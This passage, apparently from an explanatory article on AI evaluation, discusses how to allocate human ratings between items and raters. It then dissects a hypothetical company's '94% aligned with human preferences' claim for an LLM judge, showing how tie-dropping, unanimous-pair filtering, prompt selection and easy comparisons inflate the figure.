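| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
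| Job-related posts, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job-related posts, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. In another simulation with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time when 2,500 items were rated once each, but only 65% of the time when 250 items were rated ten times each. The advice to use at least ten raters per item, which The Decoder put first in its summary of the study, therefore applies to measuring the spread of opinion, not to most of the agreement rates discussed here.

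The figures for total variation also call for some caution. At 120 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight items, and at 240 per item, 250 ratings cover just one. So few items can be enough in a simulation where every item comes from the same distribution, but eight real prompts can't represent chat, mathematics, refusals and contested questions. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their results on newly collected ratings, which they say would be too expensive for their laboratory.

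A sensible way to divide 1,000 ratings when measuring an agreement rate might be to have one person rate each of 700 pairs and the same three people all rate another 100. Having 800 pairs keeps the margin small. The 100 pairs with three ratings show how often people agree with one another and are enough for the Alternative Annotator Test.

### Reading "94% aligned with human preferences"

If a company announces that its new assistant is "94% aligned with human preferences", readers can conclude almost nothing from that figure alone. It could be a win rate against a weak rival, a judge's agreement rate, a rank correlation of 0.94 or an uncorrected harmless rate.

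The company explains that its judge, a language model, agreed with people 94% of the time about which of two answers was better. The figure therefore measures the judge's agreement with people and is not evidence that people like the assistant's answers.

The report also has to say how the reference label was chosen. Three raters compared 1,000 pairs of answers, one pair per prompt, and the company kept the 600 pairs on which they all agreed. If it had used single votes instead, the formula given earlier shows that a score of 94% would have been possible only if two raters agreed at least 89% of the time. These raters agreed only 73% of the time on average, because any two of them made the same choice on all 600 unanimous pairs but, on average, on only a third of the other 400.

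The judge called 100 of the 600 pairs ties, and the company dropped those too, so the 94% is 470 matches out of 500. If the judge's ties count as misses, its agreement is 78%. Suppose the company then publishes the 400 disputed pairs, and the judge matched the majority on 240 of them. Its agreement over all 1,000 pairs is then an unremarkable 71%, though this still counts ties as misses, which is harsh.

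The raters are employees who helped write the company's guidelines, so outside users might have chosen differently. The company also tried 12 prompts for the judge on these same pairs and reported the best result. The 94% is therefore probably a little too high, and only a test on new pairs can show by how much.

Every pair contained one answer from the new assistant and one from a much older model. The judge may be good at recognising large improvements, but its results on these pairs are weak evidence that it can choose between two answers from the new assistant, as it would have to do in training.

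The margin of error on 470 out of 500 is only 2.1 points. It accounts for chance in which prompts were sampled, but not for the choice of raters, judge prompt or tie rule, all of which could change the percentage by more.

Finally, the company breaks the result down by prompt type. The judge was right on 442 of 450 general questions (98%) but only 28 of 50 health questions (56%). Disagreement among the raters can't explain the low score, because they were unanimous on all 50. With a margin of 14 points, the judge's true rate on health questions where raters agree could be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the company shouldn't rely on it for health advice without testing several hundred more pairs. For general questions, the evidence shows that when the company's own raters all preferred the same answer and the judge picked a winner, it nearly always picked that answer. This is a much narrower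 claim than the announcement made.
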